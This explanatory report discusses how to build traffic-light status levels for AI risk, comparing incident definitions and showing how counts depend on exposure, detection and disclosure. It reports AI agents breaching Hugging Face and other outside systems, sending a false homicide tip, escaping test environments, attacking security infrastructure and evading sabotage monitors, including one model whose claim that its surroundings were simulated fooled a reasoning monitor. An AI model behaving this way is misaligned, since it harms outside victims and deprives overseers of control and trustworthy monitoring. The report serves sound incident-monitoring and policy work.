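# Traffic-light indicators for AI risk: setting levels, reading incident counts and comparing developers' reports

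## What a status level for AI risk is

A status level is one of a few ordered categories, often coloured green, amber and red, that shows how serious a risk is at a given time. Armies, security services and cyber agencies use such scales so that people who cannot assess the evidence themselves know when to act. A status level for AI risk would do the same for advanced AI systems, above all for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by running software, browsing websites and sending messages. Much of the evidence would come from developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, when they publish accounts of their own systems going wrong.

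Suppose developers published six such incidents last quarter and twelve this quarter. Should a public indicator turn from green to amber?

The number of reported incidents can double whether or not the danger has grown. Agents may be breaking their limits twice as often. Developers may have run twice as many agents, which increases the total danger even though no agent has become worse. Or a developer may have searched its old records for the first time, or started publishing incidents it used to keep private, in which case the danger has not changed. Anyone who sets a colour from the count without separating these cases is partly grading how developers search for and publish incidents.

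### Why the question came up in 2026

The question became pressing because developers began to disclose that their agents had acted outside their limits. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six further reports attached. On 9 October Anthropic described more cases, including a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The same day, the White House said that AI companies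 must now notify affected parties and address such incidents (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). A week later NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

The numbers in these disclosures are uncertain. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, estimates that the true number is probably more than 80, based on a personal tally of lab reports and documented instances. That gap is larger than the doubling in the opening question.

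Incident counts also depend on which date is used. OpenAI released its six reports on a single day, so a count by publication date puts all of them in the third quarter of 2026, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the cases to October 2025. The Philadelphia tip was sent on 18 July and, according to TechRadar, nobody noticed it for 72 days. It became public in the following quarter. OpenAI warned against reading its reports as evidence of how often its models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

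ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a September 2026 executive order that told US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in their official writing, except where a statute fixes the wording. An "SI agent" in a federal text is therefore an AI agent of any ability, and the term doesn't imply that it is smarter than people.

### The basic terms

Most of the terms come from safety engineering and public health. Their everyday meanings are looser, which causes problems when people set levels. All the examples below are invented except the police tip.

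| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Something observable, such as a count, a rate or a type of behaviour, that people track because they think it moves with the risk | The number of times per quarter that agents log in to systems without permission |
| Threshold | The value or description at which the status moves from one level to the next | Amber begins when agents from two developers enter outside systems in the same quarter |
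| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set on it, as the scheme in question defines it | A model under test sends a false homicide tip to the police |
| Near miss | An event that could have become an incident but did not | An engineer finds, just before a test, that a supposedly sealed machine has a live internet connection |
| Exposure | How much opportunity there was for incidents; the denominator of a rate | Agents worked ten million hours this quarter and five million last quarter |
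| Detection probability | The chance that someone notices an incident that happened | A developer that reads one transcript in ten will miss most one-off incidents |
| Disclosure probability | The chance that a noticed incident reaches the body that counts | A developer reports break-ins at other companies but keeps purely internal ones to itself |
| Severity | How bad an incident was, or could credibly have been, on a stated scale | Breaking into a company's server ranks above filing a form that nobody processes |
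| Confidence | How sure the assessors are of a grade or level, given the quality and completeness of the evidence | Low, when the developer's own summary is the only account |
| False alarm | A rise in level when the underlying risk has not risen | A developer searches two years of old transcripts, publishes what it finds, and the status turns amber |
| Missed change | A real rise in risk that leaves the level where it was | Agents break limits twice as often, their developer publishes less, and the status stays green |

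The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines an incident more narrowly. An "SI control incident" is one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or safeguards their operator imposed to limit the task or to keep humans in charge, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat it as instructed and exclude it. A scheme that used this definition would therefore produce a different total for the same quarter than one that counted every harmful act by an agent.

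*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes borrowing the warning methods of intelligence agencies. It separates indicators from indications. An indicator is a behaviour that would signal trouble if it occurred, such as an agent acquiring computing resources without permission. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. This distinction lets analysts list the indicators before anything happens, which makes it harder to choose them afterwards to fit a conclusion.

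People most often leave out exposure and detection, and Anthropic's July disclosures illustrate both. According to Anthropic, the earliest of those incidents dated from April, but the company began the transcript review that uncovered them on 23 July. The published count therefore stayed at zero for three months after the first incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a far larger search then found four cases in which a model had reached the open internet, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no accidental route to the internet, so the relevant exposure is the much smaller number of runs with a live connection, rather than all 481 million.

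### Four kinds of level that are easy to confuse

A status level for the whole field indicates how worried an outsider should be about AI agents this quarter, whichever company made them. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes one that runs from level 0, where no signs of lost control have been observed anywhere, to level 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally failed. The evidence for such a level has to come from many developers, so differences in what they search for and publish matter a great deal.

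A capability tier grades what a single model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, has tiers called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, and it released that model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI must apply stronger safeguards to a Critical model during development and before release.

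OpenAI's "Critical" tier reflects a model's capability, not its tendency to break rules, how easily violations can be caught, or the current level of danger. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that it behaved better in a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra is harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Incidents can also happen before any model is designated Critical, as the Hugging Face breach did.

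Companies usually keep an internal risk register as well, a management document that lists risks, gives each an owner and colours it red, amber or green. An AI developer's register might list "test agents reach the open internet", owned by the head of infrastructure and amber until engineers finish isolating the test machines. The colour commonly reflects how a risk compares with what the company has decided to tolerate, or whether the repair is on schedule, so a row can turn green because management has accepted the risk. In the federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to establish indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, which is part of the groundwork for such a register. Outsiders rarely see these registers, and even if they did, they could not average several companies' amber ratings into one for the field, because each company sets its own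 tolerance.

Finally, experts set some dials by judgement. The best known is the Doomsday Clock of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit that veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. Midnight on the clock means that human technology has destroyed the world. The clock was first set in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. According to Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?*, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board has chosen the time since 2008, in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Science and Security Board's reasons for the 2026 setting included AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and the collapse of international cooperation.

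*Doomsday Clock 2026* (Rogers, 2026) explains that the clock's purpose is to start conversations, and the Bulletin does not present it as a measurement. The climate scientist Michael Mann has called it "an imperfect metaphor" because it combines risks that differ in kind and unfold at different speeds. The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* cites harsher critics, who dismiss the clock as a stunt based on subjective assessments or expect the public to stop paying attention to the repeated warnings.

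IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs an AI Safety Clock on the same model. It started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. In the latest published setting, of 16 March 2026, IMD (2026) moved it two minutes forward, to 18 minutes to midnight. Midnight here is the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (a broadly capable AI acting without human oversight) could become dangerous for humanity, so the two clocks' times are not comparable. IMD's method is more elaborate than the Bulletin's. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, a dashboard follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and staff and outside experts then weigh progress in AI's sophistication, autonomy and ability to act in the physical world against the state of regulation.

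IMD's description gives no rule for turning those inputs into minutes. The reasons it gave in March include four major model releases in 25 days, the spread of AI agents in business and the Pentagon's AI strategy. A reader cannot work out why these add up to two minutes rather than one or five. IMD says the next move will probably depend on whether "certain thresholds are crossed", and mentions agents that operate continuously across organisations with little human oversight, but it gives no values for the thresholds. This is a reasonable way to run a device for public discussion, but a poor basis for a status level that is supposed to trigger decisions, because nobody outside the panel can check a setting or anticipate the next one.

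### Where the scales come from and what they are for

The familiar older scales measure different things. DEFCON, the US military's scale of five defence readiness conditions, counts down from 5 to 1 and grades how ready the armed forces should be. The United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels, from low to critical, show how likely an attack is. The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema, in use since 2016, rates a single cyber incident from 0 to 5 by its actual or potential harm. Readiness, likelihood and harm can change independently, so if the designer of a traffic-light scale doesn't choose which of them it measures, different readers will interpret amber differently.

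These scales are all used to compress evidence. A hospital manager or a minister cannot read thousands of agent transcripts, but can read a colour in a second. However, an amber for ten trivial incidents looks the same as an amber for one grave one, unless the scheme publishes its reasons with the level.

Status levels also let many actors act together without negotiating each time. This matters for AI because the people who need the warning are often not the people who run the agents. According to TechRadar, about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, with examples involving Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

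The third and arguably most valuable use is to commit people in advance to a response. After a serious incident, everyone involved has reasons to argue that the case is special. They have less to argue about if they have already agreed what amber means and how they will respond to it. The Institute for Security and Technology gives this as one reason for its own scale, which it says should help technical staff and executives agree on response protocols before events cross critical thresholds. In AI, this groundwork was largely missing a year before the disclosures began. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs.

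A commitment of this kind also makes errors more serious. If amber obliges developers to halt certain tests, a false alarm wastes work, and a missed change leaves people relying on a green level that is no longer accurate. The commitment can also discourage developers from looking for problems and reporting them, since a developer that searches hard and publishes everything may bring the restrictions on itself.

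### The steps in building one

The work has an order, because each step uses the result of the one before.

1. Decide which events count as incidents and which as near misses, and whether twenty repetitions of the same act are one event or twenty.
2. Read the counts against exposure, detection probability and disclosure probability.
3. Grade the severity of each incident, state the confidence behind the grade, and combine both with the counts.
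4. Write down the thresholds between levels, including the conditions for moving back down.
5. Apply the draft scale to incidents that have already happened, and see whether independent assessors arrive at the same colour.
6. Allow for developers that search and disclose differently, so that the most open company does not look like the most dangerous one.
7. Attach a decision to each change of level, and name who has to take it.

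## Deciding what counts as an incident

An incident count depends heavily on how an incident is defined. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 as the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. California nevertheless said that the breach fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The same breach was reportable in the European Union. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, add that OpenAI did inform the EU's regulators, but that future incidents may fall outside the Act.

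A count of legally reportable incidents would therefore include the year's best-known case under EU law but not under California law. California still took the breach seriously. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### The official definitions

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their definition of an "SI control incident" mainly for agents in training and evaluation. National Law Review explains that it differs from a cybersecurity incident in US law, where a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the trouble, and no other computer need be involved. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outside parties and unauthorised use of physical machinery. The agencies exclude instructed actions, including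 those of agents that an attacker has tricked and models with a deliberately planted backdoor.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. SB 53, as published by the legal database CounselStack, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. New York's original version used a wider term, "safety incident". Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act* says this included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses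 California's term and almost exactly California's wording.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, according to Agent Liability EU's summary, *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting*. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that the Act does not define the word "incident" on its own or attach a reporting duty to it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its own definitions in 2024. These are not binding, but the EU wants its approach to align with the OECD's incident monitor, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

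| Term | What counts | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| SI control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures | Trivial actions, and actions that an operator or attacker directed |
| SI control near-miss (the same agencies) | An event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one | Events without such a risk |
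| Critical safety incident (SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended) | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters); death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Deception in tests designed to provoke it, and most damage to property alone unless it exceeds a billion dollars |
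| Safety incident (the RAISE Act as first signed, now replaced) | Critical harm, or an event suggesting that the model could cause it | Misbehaviour with no link to critical harm |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | Death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment | Near misses and lesser harms |
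| AI incident (OECD) | The development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads to harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Events without harm |
| AI hazard (OECD) | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Events with no plausible route to harm |

SB 53 gives two different definitions of "critical safety incident". The second is in the law's whistleblower protections, which FindLaw reproduces. Under that definition, the theft of a model's weights counts if it causes any loss of property, even if the model is not a frontier model. An employee could therefore report a critical safety incident that the employer has no duty to report.

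### Who has to report, and what outsiders will see

The reporting duties differ as much as the definitions. The table draws on the reporting section of SB 53 at CounselStack, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and, for the EU's deadlines, Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*.

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | By when | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
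| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or evaluate agents, if they choose to | NIST and NSA | No legal deadline | Details where appropriate, as early as feasible | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised totals once a year, from 1 January 2027 | In force |
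| RAISE Act | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours in imminent danger | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2028 | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Without undue delay, under the Code | No routine publication | The duty applies; signing the Code is voluntary |
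| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No routine publication | Planned start August 2026 |
| OECD definitions | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | A public monitor built from news reports | Reference definitions only |

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* distinguishes the EU's two duties to report serious AI incidents. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies that develop the largest general-purpose models, so it matters most for frontier agents. Article 73 covers systems for sensitive uses such as medicine or credit. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73's planned start date doesn't prove that companies have begun reporting under it.

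The column on publication is discouraging for anyone building a public indicator. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal where developers can file reports, and both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Outsiders get an annual total with the names removed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A quarterly status level can't be updated from annual totals, and nobody outside the agency can check how it classified an event. For now, the level has to be based mainly on what developers choose to publish, what victims reveal and what journalists find.

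The laws may also change. In August 2026 OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 that would expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The narrow definition stands until the legislature acts on these proposals. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law with incident reporting (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

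### Harm done or a limit broken

The EU and the OECD count harms as incidents, while NIST, NSA and CISA count broken limits. California and New York mostly count harms, with one exception for deception.

Outsiders can usually verify a harm, and courts have long experience of deciding who caused one, but causation still takes judgement. Latham & Watkins explain that an indirect link is enough in the Commission's draft view, so an incident is reportable if a system misreads a medical test and a doctor then harms the patient by relying on that reading. The greater weakness of counting harms is that the count may stay at zero while agents break out of their test environments every week, and rise only after somebody has suffered.

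Broken limits show up earlier, but each operator sets its own. Suppose two developers each run an agent that emails a stranger to ask for information. One developer forbids outside messages and records an incident, while the other allows them and records nothing. The stricter developer has the higher count even though the agents behaved identically. NIST, NSA and CISA include implicit policies as well as explicit ones. This covers some unwritten limits, but assessors have to work out what those limits were.

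The best remedy is probably a short common list of limits that applies to every developer, whatever its own rules permit. The agencies' examples of unauthorised payments, contact with outside parties and control of physical equipment are a good start. The list should also include entering another organisation's computers and disabling a monitor. The indicator would then count breaches of the common list, and developers could still track breaches of their own rules internally.

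Near misses, like broken limits, are worth collecting because they are more common than serious incidents, so a change may show sooner. But none of these laws requires developers to report near misses as such, and a developer that looks harder will find more of them. They should be counted separately from incidents, because combining the two lets the least reliable part of the data dominate the total.

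### Which settings and which causes

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA focuses on training and evaluation, especially of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Most of the 2026 disclosures also came from those stages. The EU's Code of Practice covers a model's whole life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, so an escape during testing can count as an incident if the harm is serious enough.

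Ordinary use is harder to cover. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. When someone runs an openly downloadable model on a private machine, its developer cannot see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. They also object to defining coverage by training compute, because an agent's danger depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. An indicator built from developers' test reports can still be useful, but its name should make the limited coverage clear, as "incidents at frontier developers" does.

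Excluding instructed actions leaves out some very serious events. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used its model Claude in a large cyberattack, splitting the job into tasks that each looked harmless. Under the agencies' definition this would presumably not be a control incident, because the attackers directed the work. It would count under the OECD's definition, which covers harmful use.

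Whether to count misuse depends on what the level should show. If it should show whether developers can control their agents, counting misuse would distort it, because the number of attacks depends on how many criminals and spies are active. If it should show the total danger from AI agents, it has to include misuse. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible two-part revision of NIST's general guidance that would also separate types of incident, with cybersecurity incidents in one part and misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions in the other.

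Assessors need the agent's logs to tell whether it acted without instructions or followed a planted command, but they may get the logs late or not at all. Some events will therefore change category months after assessors have set a level. A scheme needs a provisional category for unresolved events and a deadline for classifying them.

### From six incidents to tens of thousands

On 26 September 2026 Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published six such episodes. Mother Jones gave both figures in one article, and a reader could easily conclude that the companies had hidden nearly all the episodes.

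Much of the gap comes from the definition of an incident. The larger figure includes failed attempts to get round safeguards as well as successful ones, and internal tests as well as real use. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. Most of the episodes had caused no known real-world harm. Some of the gap may well also be concealment or delay, as Mills' sources said many of the episodes were not yet public.

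Such a broad definition makes a large total almost inevitable. Mills' sources said that companies such as Anthropic conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a developer makes 500,000 runs and flags 2% of them, it has 10,000 episodes. If it doubles the runs next quarter, it will have 20,000, even though the model has not changed. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape the test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment. The company had designed the experiment so that the model could not complete the task without escaping, and it also chose how many times to run it.

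Other totals fall in between, such as the TechRadar author's tally of more than 80. Bonta, announcing California's lawsuit, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The statement CBS News quoted includes no definition of an incident, so it is hard to know whether the two figures confirm each other, share a source or match by chance.

Deliberate stress tests shouldn't go into an incident count. They are better reported as a rate on a fixed test, such as the share of runs in which a model tries to escape. SB 53 excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it, presumably for a similar reason. The agencies' definition may not exclude every stress test. An attack on the environment wouldn't count if the testers told the agent to make it, because it was instructed. But if they only set the agent an impossible task and it broke out by itself, the escape was arguably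 uninstructed and would count.

Excluding everything that happens during testing would go much too far, though, because it would remove the Hugging Face breach, which took place during a cybersecurity test. A workable rule is to exclude an episode only if the testers set out to provoke that behaviour and its effects stayed inside the test environment, so that anything reaching a real outside system counts, whatever the testers intended.

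### One form on a live website

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions differ. A developer is testing an agent on office work and has told it that it may read public websites but not submit anything. The agent files an application for a market stall on a city's live website under a made-up name. A clerk deletes the application the next morning, and no harm results.

| Definition | Does the episode count? |
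|---|---|
| SI control incident | Yes, if assessors consider it significant. The agent broke an explicit rule and nobody told it to |
| SI control near-miss | Probably, if assessors decide that it was too minor to be an incident. An agent that files one form against instructions could foreseeably file a worse one |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended) | No. It caused no injury or catastrophe, and the agent did not deceive its developer |
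| Safety incident (the RAISE Act as first signed) | Probably not. Nobody requested the behaviour, but a stall application hardly suggests that the model could cause critical harm |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | No. The episode caused none of the listed harms |
| AI incident (OECD) | No, because no harm resulted |
| AI hazard (OECD) | Only if assessors can describe a plausible route from the form to a harm |
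| A flagged episode, as in the September reports | Almost certainly |

Small changes to the story can move it between rows. If the city's page had contained hidden text telling agents to submit the form, and the agent had obeyed, the episode would no longer meet the agencies' definition. If the clerk had approved the application and a real trader had lost a stall, it would count as an OECD incident. If the agent had also hidden the submission from its developer, the episode would come closer to meeting the Californian definition but still fall short without evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

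The classification of real episodes is just as open to dispute. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mother Jones reports that the company did not consider any of these actions breaches, but Mills' list of that week's disclosures includes attempts to hack US government sites. An indicator's assessors need the facts so that they can apply their own definition of an incident, rather than leave the choice to whoever writes the announcement.

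### One event or many

A scheme also needs a rule for how many incidents an episode contains. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and attacked one company, which could be one incident or several hundred. TechRadar's list of victims includes a security vendor and 14 other systems that had installed a malicious software package. That is one incident if the scheme counts packages and 15 if it counts affected systems. When OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, someone could have counted 53 privacy violations.

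Official guidance gives little help. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the EU's draft guidelines for Article 73 for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. Its counterexample is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices collapsed within minutes. That incident can't be reduced to a single trade or program. The paper also argues that the cyberattack Anthropic reported would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because the harm came from many small tasks combined. The OECD's definition allows for a series of events but doesn't specify where one series ends and the next begins.

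The most sensible unit for setting a status level is the underlying fault, so all actions that follow from the same fault at the same developer count as one incident until someone fixes it. If an engineer leaves a test machine connected to the internet and the agent gets out twenty times, the escapes share a cause, so they are much weaker evidence about the field than twenty escapes from twenty separately secured environments.

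Counting underlying failures instead of individual events can reverse a trend. Suppose published incidents rise from six in one quarter to twelve in the next, and eight of the twelve came through one badly configured connection. If all the other incidents had separate causes, the number of failures fell from six to five.

Grouping hides scale, since an incident with one agent and an incident with five hundred each add one to the total. The scheme should therefore publish the number of agents, actions and affected organisations beside each incident, and use the severity grade to show the size of the harm. Grouping also depends on an investigation that may take months, and a developer has an obvious interest in finding a single cause. Separate victims should count as separate incidents until there is evidence of a common cause. If investigators later merge them, the scheme can openly correct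 the past figure.

### Changing a definition without moving the level

Definitions of an AI incident will have to change. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards for AI incidents exist yet. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 were still discussing consistent terms for classifying them. New York replaced its definition before the law took effect. If California adopts the November recommendations, its Office of Emergency Services will probably receive more reports the following year, even if every model behaves as before.

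Suppose a scheme counts only harm to outsiders, and records four incidents in the first quarter and five in the second. Before the third quarter, its managers widen the definition to include broken limits. The count rises to thirteen, and the indicator turns amber. When someone applies the new definition to the old records, the count is thirteen for the first quarter and twelve for the second. The amber was a false alarm caused by the change in definition.

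Preventing this takes three habits. The managers freeze the definition for a stated period, perhaps a year, so that nobody can adjust it during an awkward quarter. They number and date each version, and print the version number beside every total. When they change the definition, they apply the new version to past events and publish the old and new series together for at least a few quarters, so that readers can see how much of any change in the count came from the new definition.

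Assessors can reclassify old events only if someone recorded the facts separately from the verdict. If an entry reads only "critical safety incident: no", they can't reclassify the event when the definition changes, and they can't reclassify events from California's anonymised annual totals either. A useful entry records what the operator told the agent, what the agent did, which limit it broke, whether the testers meant to provoke the behaviour, which outside systems it reached and what harm followed. It also gives the dates of the act, its discovery and its publication. With those facts, an assessor can classify the Hugging Face breach under any definition in the first table or any later one.

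Some past counts cannot be redone under the new definition. Developers that never logged near misses, for example, cannot produce last year's figure. In that case the managers should mark a break in the series and start a new one, and the first count under the new definition should not change the level by itself. A single serious event can still change it, because judging that event doesn't require a comparison with the previous quarter.

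## What an incident count can and cannot show

A fixed definition makes two totals comparable, but it doesn't explain why they differ. The number of incidents that reaches the public depends on four quantities multiplied together:

expected reported count = exposure × true incident rate × detection probability × disclosure probability

Suppose one developer's agents work for 10 million hours in a quarter and break a limit four times per million hours, causing 40 incidents. Staff notice 30% of them, or 12, and the developer publishes half of those, so the public hears of six. The table starts from these figures and doubles one factor at a time.

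| What changes | Agent-hours (millions) | Incidents per million hours | Share detected | Share disclosed | True incidents | Expected reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting quarter) | 10 | 4 | 30% | 50% | 40 | 6 |
| The developer runs twice as many agents | 20 | 4 | 30% | 50% | 80 | 12 |
| Agents break limits twice as often | 10 | 8 | 30% | 50% | 80 | 12 |
| Staff search twice as effectively | 10 | 4 | 60% | 50% | 40 | 12 |
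| The company publishes everything it notices | 10 | 4 | 30% | 100% | 40 | 12 |

The published count doubles in all four cases, but the true number of incidents doubles in only two. In practice, several factors change at once. If exposure and detection each rise by only 40%, the count almost doubles (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Changes can also cancel out. If agents break limits twice as often but the company publishes a quarter of the incidents it notices instead of half, the count stays at six.

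*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) both separate exposure from the rate of harm, but they treat noticing and reporting incidents as one factor. For AI developers, the two are worth separating because they can move in opposite directions. A company may install better monitoring, and so notice more incidents, in the same quarter that its lawyers become more cautious about reporting them.

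The formula is a simplification. Staff are more likely to notice an attack on another company than a stray web form, so detection probability varies with severity, and assessors should ideally apply the formula to each severity grade separately. The formula also assumes that every report is genuine. The expected count is an average, so actual counts will vary from quarter to quarter.

### How much a search can miss

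Outsiders rarely learn how likely a developer is to detect an incident, but Anthropic's searches of its own records give some idea. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed, so a count that relied on victims coming forward would have missed both break-ins.

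Anthropic later said the review had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The later search covered 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

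The first review found three of the four incidents now known. Its true detection rate is at most 75%, because both searches may have missed other incidents. The known total for the first quarter of 2026 rose from zero to one long after the quarter had ended. Assessors setting a status level in April would have used the wrong count, even if they had considered all the evidence then available.

Detection can get worse as models change. Anthropic tested a new monitor, an AI system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on the three original incidents. It missed the one that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. If newer models write more persuasive justifications, a developer relying on this kind of monitor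 could see its incident count fall while the behaviour got worse.

### What the yearly totals leave out

The most widely quoted totals come from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced public collection of incidents reported in the news. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Random variation can't plausibly explain a rise that large. Wider use of AI, more journalists covering it and more dangerous systems could each explain it, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

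The totals aren't final either. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database continually updates its figures for past years. Totals also depend on who collects them. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor reached a count of 435 in one month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. That monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

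Because both collections draw on news reports, Mengesha and colleagues expect them to contain too many sudden, dramatic events covered in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice may never produce a news story, and neither will an agent that breaks out of a test environment if its developer doesn't report the escape.

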